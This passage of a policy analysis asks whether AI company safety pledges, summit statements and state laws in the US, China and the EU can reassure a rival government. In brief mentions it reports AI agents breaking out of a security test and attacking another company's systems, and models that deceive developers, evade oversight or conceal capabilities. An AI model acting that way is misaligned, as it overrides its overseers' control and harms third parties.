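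Domestic surveillance differs because companies sell the systems directly to the state. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek on its trade blacklist, accusing them of aiding repression in Xinjiang. SenseTime and Megvii publicly objected. Washington had other reasons to hold back Chinese technology companies at the time, so its accusation isn't neutral evidence. But all three companies later signed the AIIA commitments, whose text would not have required them to give up police contracts.

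Chinese regulation leaves much the same gap. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company builds for the PLA's internal use. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. No AIIA signatory is known to have publicly refused the PLA or the security services anything. If one refused in private, it would have no obvious equivalent of Judge Lin's court to turn to.

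### What civilian testing can still do

A perfectly kept pledge could even be a little worrying to a government that mainly fears the other state's deliberate use of AI, because a company that protects its weights from theft and fixes its models' faults also gives its country's military a more secure and dependable tool.

The pledges may still reduce accidents, though, because states often build on the same models that companies sell to everyone else. According to the California court, Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and some of its protections exist in both the commercial version of Claude and Claude Gov, the version for national security users. The commercial version also has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov's monitor can't intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. If pre-release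 testing revealed a tendency to exceed instructions, the government version could benefit if Anthropic trained it out, but might not if Anthropic only blocked bad outputs as they appeared.

Testing also produces knowledge that a military can use even if it rejects the company's limits. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposals on an understanding of how Claude behaves and fails. An officer who thought Anthropic had no right to set rules could still use the same evidence to decide not to let Claude fire a weapon.

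How much civilian testing helps a rival depends on how much of the rival's concern is about accidents rather than deliberate use. To illustrate with invented numbers, Beijing might see a 4% chance each year that an American military AI system will seriously harm China by accident and a 6% chance that somebody will use one to do so deliberately. If civilian testing halved the accident risk, the total would fall only from about 10% to about 8%.

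The benefit could be larger in a crisis, when an accident might look like an attack. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not deliberate. Better-tested models would make such an accident less likely. But they wouldn't make a government's denial more believable, because the government could have ordered the attack without any of its companies breaking a pledge.

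## Does a pledge bind a state that presents it at a summit?

A government could become answerable for its companies' pledges by promising other governments that the companies will keep them. Neither Washington nor Beijing has done so. But since 2023 governments have repeatedly announced company promises at international summits alongside their own statements, and when a minister reads out a list of companies, observers abroad may think the state itself is making a commitment.

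### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Beforehand, its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. Each company wrote its own policy, so there was no common text. In a separate document, the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to identify shared risks and keep talking, but they promised nothing about the company policies. Britain also set up a public institute to test models.

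On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the pledge by 16 companies, and leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both documents. In the declaration, the leaders "note" the company commitments, a weaker verb than they use in the next paragraph, where they "welcome" their own plan for cooperation on safety science.

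The ministers went a little further. They recognised their role in setting up national frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models. They also said they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of" having proposals ready before the next summit. Their examples of severe risk were models that evade human oversight and models that help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons. The second example leaves out weapons work by governments.

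China signed neither document. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials attended in person and took part in that day's discussions. The day before, Zhipu had promised to stop work on any model whose risks it couldn't contain, but the Chinese government made no matching promise. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) described the joint participation of Chinese and American companies as particularly significant, but noted that most of the state documents had support only from a group of Western-allied democracies.

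The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and China reversed the positions they had taken at Seoul. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that China signed the final statement with about 60 others, while the United States and Britain declined. The statement mostly promoted AI development and didn't contain the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose. France signed it but took on no duty to check the companies' frameworks.

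CAICT's president presented the 2025 China framework in Shanghai that July, at a session hosted by CnAISDA. According to the account published with CnAISDA's text, four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, attended, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Shanghai's executive vice mayor and the head of an innovation centre under the state planning agency gave speeches. Officials therefore gave the event some prestige, but a research institute released the pledge. The Chinese government published its own action plan for global AI governance the same day, but did not take responsibility for the companies' promises.

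At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced voluntary commitments by Indian and foreign developers to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both commitments are useful, but neither would keep a dangerous model off the market.

| Summit | Company promises | Who presented them | Governments' own text | Did the US sign? | Did China sign? |
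|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Separate safety policies | Britain | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul commitments | Britain and South Korea | Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement | Yes, both | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Frameworks due under the Seoul commitments | The companies | Final statement | No | Yes |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 2025 China framework | CAICT | China's own action plan | Not a joint text | China issued it |
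| New Delhi, 2026 | Usage findings and language tests | India | New Delhi declaration | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China signed the same text only at Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither text limits what a company may build. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that corporate leaders now take part in the summits and that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI.

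### How a state binds itself by speaking

A state can bind itself through public statements, without a treaty. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. That year the French president and his ministers had said publicly, including at a press conference and on television, that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that these statements legally bound France, even though it had received nothing in return. Since France now had to stop, the Court saw nothing left to decide.

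The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its guiding principles of 2006. Four of them bear on AI pledges:

1. The speaker must have authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it automatically. Others can bind the state only in areas where it has authorised them to.
2. The state must show publicly that it means to be bound. The words, the circumstances and other states' reactions all count as evidence.
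3. The declaration must be clear and specific. If there is doubt, lawyers should read it narrowly.
4. One state can't create duties for another without its consent.

Once a declaration binds a state, the state may not revoke it arbitrarily, particularly if others have relied on it. A rival would therefore have good reason to prefer a binding declaration to a company policy, which a board can rewrite and publish on the same day.

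Judges are reluctant to find that a state has bound itself by a unilateral declaration. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to hold Mali to something its president had said in an interview about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted to be bound. A judge could apply the same reasoning to the United States and China, whose leaders met in September 2026 and settled for a dialogue and an incident channel.

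Some Chinese statements are closer to the French ones than any company pledge is, because they concern the state's own conduct. At Davos in January 2025, according to Concordia AI, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition" over AI. Even if Ding had the authority to bind China, his promise would be too vague to do so, since nobody could say which training run would count as reckless. President Xi certainly had the authority when he said at the White House in September 2026 that it was critical to keep AI development under human control, but he was describing a goal and did not promise any specific action.

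### Donelan, CAICT and Trump

Donelan wasn't a foreign minister, but she might have been able to bind Britain within her own field. The Court accepted in a 2006 case between Congo and Rwanda that ministers with technical portfolios can sometimes do this. But in her statement, which the UK government published at the end of the summit, companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". At most, Britain promised to collaborate. Donelan also couldn't make promises for the United States, which had only noted the companies' commitments, or for China, which had signed nothing.

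CAICT fails the first test because its president heads a research institute and nothing public suggests that Beijing authorised him to bind China internationally. The text he presented also describes itself as industry self-regulation. An American lawyer could argue that CAICT was acting for its ministry, but that would show only that the Chinese government had released a document containing companies' promises.

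President Trump's signature on the 2026 accord is the hardest case. He is both head of state and head of government, so his authority isn't in doubt, and he signed in public alongside the six executives. This is the closest either government has come to putting its own name to a company pledge.

The passages that Republic World quotes from the accord he signed give the US government nothing to do. They say that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and, at the end, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Connor Martin, the former foreign-investment official who objected to the accord's wording, noted in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that even the companies say "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall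 said that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms, and the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Even if the government had promised something in the accord, a text this loose would probably not count as clear and specific.

Trump's phrase "morally binding" also suggests that he was not making a legal commitment, since he used it to describe an accord that everyone understood to be voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the document to "a constitution". Although constitutions are binding, the comparison is weak evidence that he meant to bind the United States, because he made it as a compliment after a White House lunch.

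One possible reply draws on the Nuclear Tests cases. The French president didn't say he was creating a legal obligation either, and critics of the judgment say the Court read more into his remarks than he meant. A bold judge might do the same with Trump's signature. But France was talking about tests that it ran and could stop itself, whereas the accord is about what companies do. A state can promise to control its companies, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention do when they agree to prohibit such weapons on their territory, but it has to say so. If the accord had said "The United States will not allow any company under its jurisdiction to release a model that fails an agreed test", Trump's signature would have meant something quite different to Beijing.

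The signature may have been meant for American AI companies rather than Beijing. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety, and Martin suggests that companies could read Trump's signature as a sign that enforcers wouldn't apply those rules to them. Such a signal would be useful to Anthropic and Google.

Even a binding declaration would probably never come before a court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The declaration's value would be mainly diplomatic, because the other side could accuse the state itself of breaking its word.

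### If a company breaks its word

A state can also be responsible for harm without having promised anything. Suppose an American company that signed a pledge skips its outside audit, and its AI agents then break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the United States would be responsible only if the break-in counted as its own act and breached an obligation it owed to China.

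The articles treat private conduct as the state's in a few narrow situations. Three of them matter most here:

| Article | When a company's act counts as the state's | The hospital break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The law gives the company governmental authority, and it is using that authority | No, if the company was running an ordinary commercial product |
| 8 | The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Only if officials directed the break-in |
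| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | Only if Washington embraced the break-in |

Public sponsorship alone doesn't trigger Article 11, because a state doesn't adopt conduct merely by supporting or endorsing it, according to the Commission's commentary. The best-known example of adoption is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court held that the militants' occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. Trump endorsed a promise that models wouldn't hack other people's systems. He would have to embrace the hacking itself to make the hospital break-in an American act.

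China controls its companies more closely than the United States does, but according to the same commentary, state ownership alone doesn't make a company's conduct the state's. Even a breach by state-owned China Mobile wouldn't automatically be a breach by China. If officials ordered a company to attack a foreign system, Article 8 would apply whether or not the company had signed a pledge. An American lawyer would still need evidence of the order, which would most likely be in a ministry's files or not written down at all.

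Skipping the audit wouldn't itself breach international law, because the company promised the audit in a voluntary accord and the United States doesn't owe it to China.

A pledge could matter indirectly because of what it allows a government to know. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to cyberattacks. On a broad reading, the United States could be responsible if it knew an American company's agents were attacking Chinese hospitals and did nothing.

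Under the 2026 accord, auditors report to the company's board, so the government might never learn what they found. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that Congressman Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead. That would let officials step in sooner, but it would also make it harder for them to tell Beijing that they hadn't known about the findings, which might make the change less attractive to the White House.

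### What a default costs the sponsor

Governments aren't legally responsible for these pledges, so only political consequences can bind them. In Fearon's terms, a government that sponsors a pledge ties its hands only if someone will punish the government when a company breaks the pledge.

Britain seems to have faced almost no consequences when companies failed to keep the Seoul commitments. When 60 parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, they accused Google, not the government that had announced the pledge, of breaking its word. Ministers don't appear to have had much trouble over the three Chinese signatories' missing frameworks either.

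Rishi Sunak and President Biden had both left office by the time the frameworks were due. Sunak's government lost an election six weeks after the Seoul summit, and the UK government's announcement now carries a notice that it was published under him. Both countries' new governments refused to sign the Paris statement. A legal obligation would have passed to them automatically, but they could treat the political one as their predecessors' achievement.

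Trump is more exposed, because he signed the accord himself. Five weeks before the midterm elections, he told reporters that "we're going to have it be nice and safe" (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). A Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by The News International had just found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent major damage. If a signatory's model caused a disaster in the United States, his opponents would bring up the accord.

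But a rival government needs a penalty for breaking the pledge itself, while American voters would be reacting to harm at home. They would probably never hear about a missed audit, and might not care much about an accident that hurt only people in China. The White House has also prepared to blame the companies. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which is a fair principle but leaves the government with little responsibility.

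The Chinese government risks even less. CAICT presented the Chinese text, so no national leader's reputation depends on it, and domestic critics have little room to complain. If the companies ignored it, the main consequence might be that foreign scientists were less willing to praise the next version in Shanghai.

A government could penalize companies for breaking their pledges, for instance by announcing that a signatory that skips its tests will lose public contracts. The hosts of the five summits attached no such penalty to the company promises they presented.

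### Groundwork or substitute

Freshfields was hopeful that the Seoul commitments would help prepare for later agreements between governments, noting that voluntary commitments have long been a tool for governing new technologies. On this view, companies work out in practice which thresholds are usable, and states then agree on common ones. That was roughly the Seoul ministers' plan. Concordia AI likewise saw the differences between the Seoul and Chinese pledges as a chance for each side to learn from the other.

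The Paris summit was the first real test of this view, and the result counted against it. But one missed target is weak evidence, because the American administration had changed only three weeks before the summit and states often need many years to agree on limits to a technology.

Some sponsors of company pledges meant them as a first step. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges wouldn't be enough and so followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order.

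The opposing view is that pledges let governments avoid making their own commitments. Sacks came close to saying so when he called the accord "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry quoted by Nautilus, read the accord as an agreement "not to be regulated". Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blamed Washington, Beijing and the industry for choosing "ceremony over action" when Xi visited.

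Showing that officials present company pledges as a substitute for state commitments is much easier than showing that the pledges displaced any. Sanger agrees with Sacks that international agreements come slowly. The Biden administration needed about 18 months to get Beijing to accept one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If no treaty on frontier models was within reach, the accord can't have prevented one. But it may still have reduced the pressure to start work on one, since Trump could tell worried voters that he had already acted.

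The two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons provides for no inspectors or penalties, and a lawyer might doubt that it binds anyone, but it covers decisions that their own governments make. If a Chinese or American commander handed such a decision to a machine, the other side would know which government had broken its promise.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests a way to proceed without trusting pledges. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, so each country should reduce the risks of its own AI for its own benefit while officials from both countries exchange information about dangers and how to test for them. An American official who hears that China takes a risk "very seriously" can't just believe it, but detailed questions will often show whether the Chinese side has thought hard about the problem.

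Officials could draw some of those questions from the company pledges. American officials could ask their counterparts what counts as a "realistic" risk baseline, and Chinese officials could ask who will choose Meta's auditor. Even a vague answer would be informative, because it would come from a government rather than a company.

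## Does turning a pledge into law make it more credible abroad?

A government that writes company pledges into law can require companies to publish what they used to publish by choice, fine them for breaking their own rules, send in auditors and protect staff who report a breach. A company's board can't repeal the law. But the American laws passed so far let companies set their own thresholds, leave enforcement to officials in the company's home country and give foreign governments no way to sue.

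### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He signed its replacement, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

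The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

1. write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk
2. publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the release of each new frontier model
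3. publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
4. report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
5. send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally
6. avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether they are following their framework

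A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't require the victims to be American.

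New York and Illinois copied much of this wording. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July. The table uses the texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

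| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
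| Who can sue for the fine | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty is $1,000 for each day they fail to file. New York's law has a similar requirement. Neither state uses the filing to decide whether a model is safe.

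### What the companies can no longer do

Under SB 53, California could fine a company that released a model covered by the law but published the test results three weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that quietly dropped a category of safety tests from its framework would probably also break the law, which requires companies to publish and justify such changes.

SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic ended its general pledge to pause, and the law did not prevent the change. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, as the law requires when a company changes its framework. A company must keep a promise to stop only until it rewrites that promise, and it may start following the new version up to 30 days before publishing it.

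The ban on false statements gives a foreign government more reason to trust what companies say. California can now punish a company for announcing that it tested whether a model gives help with pathogens when it didn't. But the company can still choose an easy test and describe it honestly.

SB 53's fines are small for the companies it covers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the least that the law covers, takes in that much in less than 18 hours. If the company expected to earn an extra $50 million by skipping the last month of testing to release a model early, one maximum fine wouldn't change its decision. But a fine might also lead to lawsuits, resignations and hearings, and a company could commit several violations at once, so the consequences of being caught could be much worse.

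### What reaches Beijing

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These rules make it more likely that California officials will learn when a company skips a test.

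Turning a pledge into law does much less for Beijing. California exempts whistleblowers' reports, incident reports and assessments of internal models from its public records law. From January 2027, it will publish yearly reports with anonymised and aggregated information. A Chinese official might learn from these that employees had reported violations, but not which company they worked for. The federal government could learn more, since state officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports on to it.

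The 2026 incidents that worried foreign governments might not be reportable. Under all three laws, a critical safety incident usually requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the required sense and what behaviour the test was designed to bring out. A similar break-in at a Chinese company could therefore be missing from California's statistics.

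Illinois's audits should give Beijing more to read than California's law does. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois requires an audit every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the company may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

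The 2026 accord, by contrast, lets a company keep its auditor's report private. But the Illinois auditor checks only whether the company followed its own rules and the law. Like the accord's auditor, it doesn't judge whether those rules are any good.

### A state law is weak evidence about Washington

Beijing could reasonably conclude from these laws that California, New York and Illinois want some control over frontier AI. It could probably infer less from the laws about the federal government, which runs the armed forces and foreign policy.

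The governors of California and Illinois have presented their laws as replacements for federal action. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom on the need for state policies "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". According to the Springfield Business Journal, Pritzker complained when he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar.

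So a state law might even lower a rival's confidence in Washington. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing is 30% confident that the federal government wants to restrain frontier AI. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a big state passes its own law, since Congress might have acted first. If it doesn't, frustrated state legislators make the chance 70%. Once the state passes a law, Beijing's confidence in Washington should fall to

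(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.15 / 0.64 ≈ 23%

Beijing could become more confident in the companies at the same time, because they now face fines.

President Trump has also tried to take control of AI regulation away from the states. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that he issued an executive order to that end just over a week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it couldn't repeal them, because only Congress or the courts can override a state statute. Congress had considered overriding state laws in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

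Congress has also been slow to write national rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. It stalled, like the reporting bills. If it had passed, Beijing would have had much better reason to think that Washington had accepted some responsibility, because federal officials would have run the tests.

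All three state laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. The Pentagon could therefore write a contract that releases a company from part of the law, and Beijing would probably never see it.

A federal country is responsible under international law for what its states do. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, California's officials count as organs of the United States. But the United States has promised China nothing about SB 53, so China would have no legal complaint merely because California's attorney general decided not to enforce the law.

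### Fines from Brussels

A company that sells in Europe can face an enforcer that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

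For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million. If the company stood to gain $50 million by skipping tests, it would lose on average if the chance of a full fine was above about 8%. The Commission can also demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't give officials powers like these.

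Companies can show that they comply by following the Commission's July 2025 code of practice. Under its safety chapter, a company goes ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria, as in the Seoul commitments, but it must give its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which can object. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty.

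Companies that don't sign the European code still have to obey the Act. DeepSeek may have had this in mind when it wrote its December 2026 policy, whose four areas of risk are nearly the same as the four the code singles out. The lists could also be similar because researchers everywhere now worry about the same things.

Washington and Beijing could both give some weight to a European Commission finding, because the Commission has little reason to cover up for OpenAI or Alibaba. But neither would consider the Commission perfectly neutral. Beijing would be wary because most EU members are American military allies, and Washington has accused the EU of using its technology rules against American companies. In September 2025, President Trump threatened trade retaliation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. If such threats made the Commission more lenient towards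 American developers, Beijing would have to give less weight to a lack of findings against them.

The power to fine AI developers is also too new to have much of a record. Under another EU technology law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a dangerous model could be obsolete before the Commission reached a decision.

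European regulators can also struggle to enforce the law against a company that has little business in Europe. In January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek about its handling of personal data, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Such an order could keep an app off Italian phones, but no regulator can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. The AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security and largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

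### From the AIIA's pledges to Chinese rules

Chinese industry pledges have turned into law before. Singer traces two sets of binding rules to recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline that AIIA groups led by CAICT officials drew up in 2019 and 2020. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see on services such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), took effect in March 2022. Those on "deep synthesis", including deepfakes, followed in January 2023. If the AIIA commitments of December 2024 took as long to become law, binding rules might arrive in 2027 or 2028.

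This precedent may not apply to dangerous capabilities. The early pledges served the Chinese government's existing goal of controlling what people saw online. A rule that made Alibaba withhold a profitable model would conflict with the government's plans for economic growth.

The texts also show what Chinese regulators have chosen to control:

| Rules | What triggers the main duties | What companies must do |
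|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2022 | A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people | Register the algorithm and assess its security |
| Deep synthesis, 2023 | Tools that make or alter content, with extra duties for faces, voices and national security | Label content that could mislead people, and assess the riskier tools |
| Generative AI, 2023 | A service offered to the public in China | Control training data and output, and assess and register services that can influence opinion |

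None of these duties depends on whether a model can design a pathogen or hack into a bank. This supports a finding by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that counted Chinese safety results. According to The Indian Express, the firm found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to assess risks based on what their models can do.

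China's official AI Safety Governance Framework covers the dangers that matter most to Washington more fully than the industry pledge that followed it. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), in September 2024. The document warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might replicate themselves and try to seize control from humans. Three months later, the industry pledge, the AIIA commitments, left out the weapons and addressed loss of control only through research on "uncontrollable elements".

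TC260 also proposed registering systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and requiring them to have safety protections throughout their life. These duties would depend on a system's capability. But the committee didn't give a number for the threshold, and the framework is guidance, not binding regulation. The latest version also covers models that deceive evaluators or conceal their capabilities, but SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties linked to capability in it either.

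Two Chinese texts from 2026 do little to change this. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, is the first Chinese law of its rank to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no test for developers to meet. According to Mint, the 2026 guidelines on AI agents make "safety and controllability" fundamental principles. A regulator could use that phrase against a company whose agents ignored instructions, but it doesn't specify a level of ability at which a developer must stop.

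SemiAnalysis's finding therefore holds up against these texts, but it can make the American approach look better than it is. SB 53 applies because of computing power and revenue, and the company then decides for itself which capabilities are dangerous. Computing power is a rough guide. By a standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each word or word fragment in the training data, DeepSeek's V3 took

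6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

to pre-train in 2024. That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Efficient developers could produce quite dangerous models without reaching either.

The export controls Beijing proposed in October 2026 depend partly on a model's size and world ranking, so it can write thresholds into rules. If it used similar thresholds to require that AI models at home be tested for weapons capabilities, that would be much better evidence of restraint than another company signing the AIIA commitments.

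Chinese law is also stronger than the American state laws in one way, because the CAC can refuse to let a company launch a chatbot to the public. The state laws give no official in California, New York or Illinois that power. US officials know that the CAC uses it to control political content, but they don't know whether the CAC would use it to stop a model that complied with China's political content rules and was good at designing viruses.

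### How long would the law last?

New York shows how quickly an American state can revise an AI safety law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the attorney general would have been able to read companies' unredacted safety protocols. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In March, a State Senate bill repealed the whole article before it took effect and replaced it with one that has no prohibition on deployment and maximum fines a tenth as large.

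California, with SB 1047, and New York have both tried to create a legal duty to stop, and neither attempt survived. However, every step was public, so Beijing could follow it. New York's legislators had to vote on a bill that contained the word "repealed", whereas a company can change its framework with only its own approval.

Congress could override all three state laws with one federal statute. If it replaced them with a national testing requirement, Beijing would have more reason for confidence. If it blocked them without a replacement, American companies would no longer face most of the legal penalties described in this section, except in Europe.

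The CAC can rewrite its own regulations without a vote in the legislature. Only the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can change the Cybersecurity Law, but the Communist Party controls both bodies. Formal repeal matters less in China, because officials can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. American prosecutors can do that too. Only the attorney general can seek the fines in SB 53, and one who disliked the law could choose not to bring cases. Employees' own lawsuits under its whistleblower rules would then be the only enforcement left. But California's voters elect the attorney general, and reporters and opponents are free to ask why there have been no cases.

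### Which of the five conditions improve

Turning a pledge into law improves visibility abroad most, because companies must publish on time, can't legally lie about what they publish, and in Illinois will have to release an outside party's report. It also makes opting out harder. Meta could refuse the European code but not the AI Act, and Microsoft and Amazon could stay out of the 2026 accord but would still be subject to SB 53 if they trained large enough models. Coverage improves somewhat because companies can't simply opt out, although cheaply trained models can fall below the thresholds and governments have exempted much of their own use.

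Law has done less to stop companies from doing what they otherwise would. The European code comes closest, since an outside authority can challenge a company's decision to go ahead. The American states enforce whatever a company has most recently promised, and China's binding rules mostly cover other matters.

These laws have hardly changed either state's responsibility to its rival. Chinese regulations come from the national government, so Beijing would find it harder to disown them than the AIIA commitments, but it has no obligation to other countries to keep them. Washington can't easily take credit for laws that its president has tried to block. If Congress required every frontier model to pass a federal test of whether it would help with biological weapons, China still couldn't sue over a missed test, but its diplomats could ask the US government why it had allowed the model's release.

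## When have states relied on industry self-regulation across borders?

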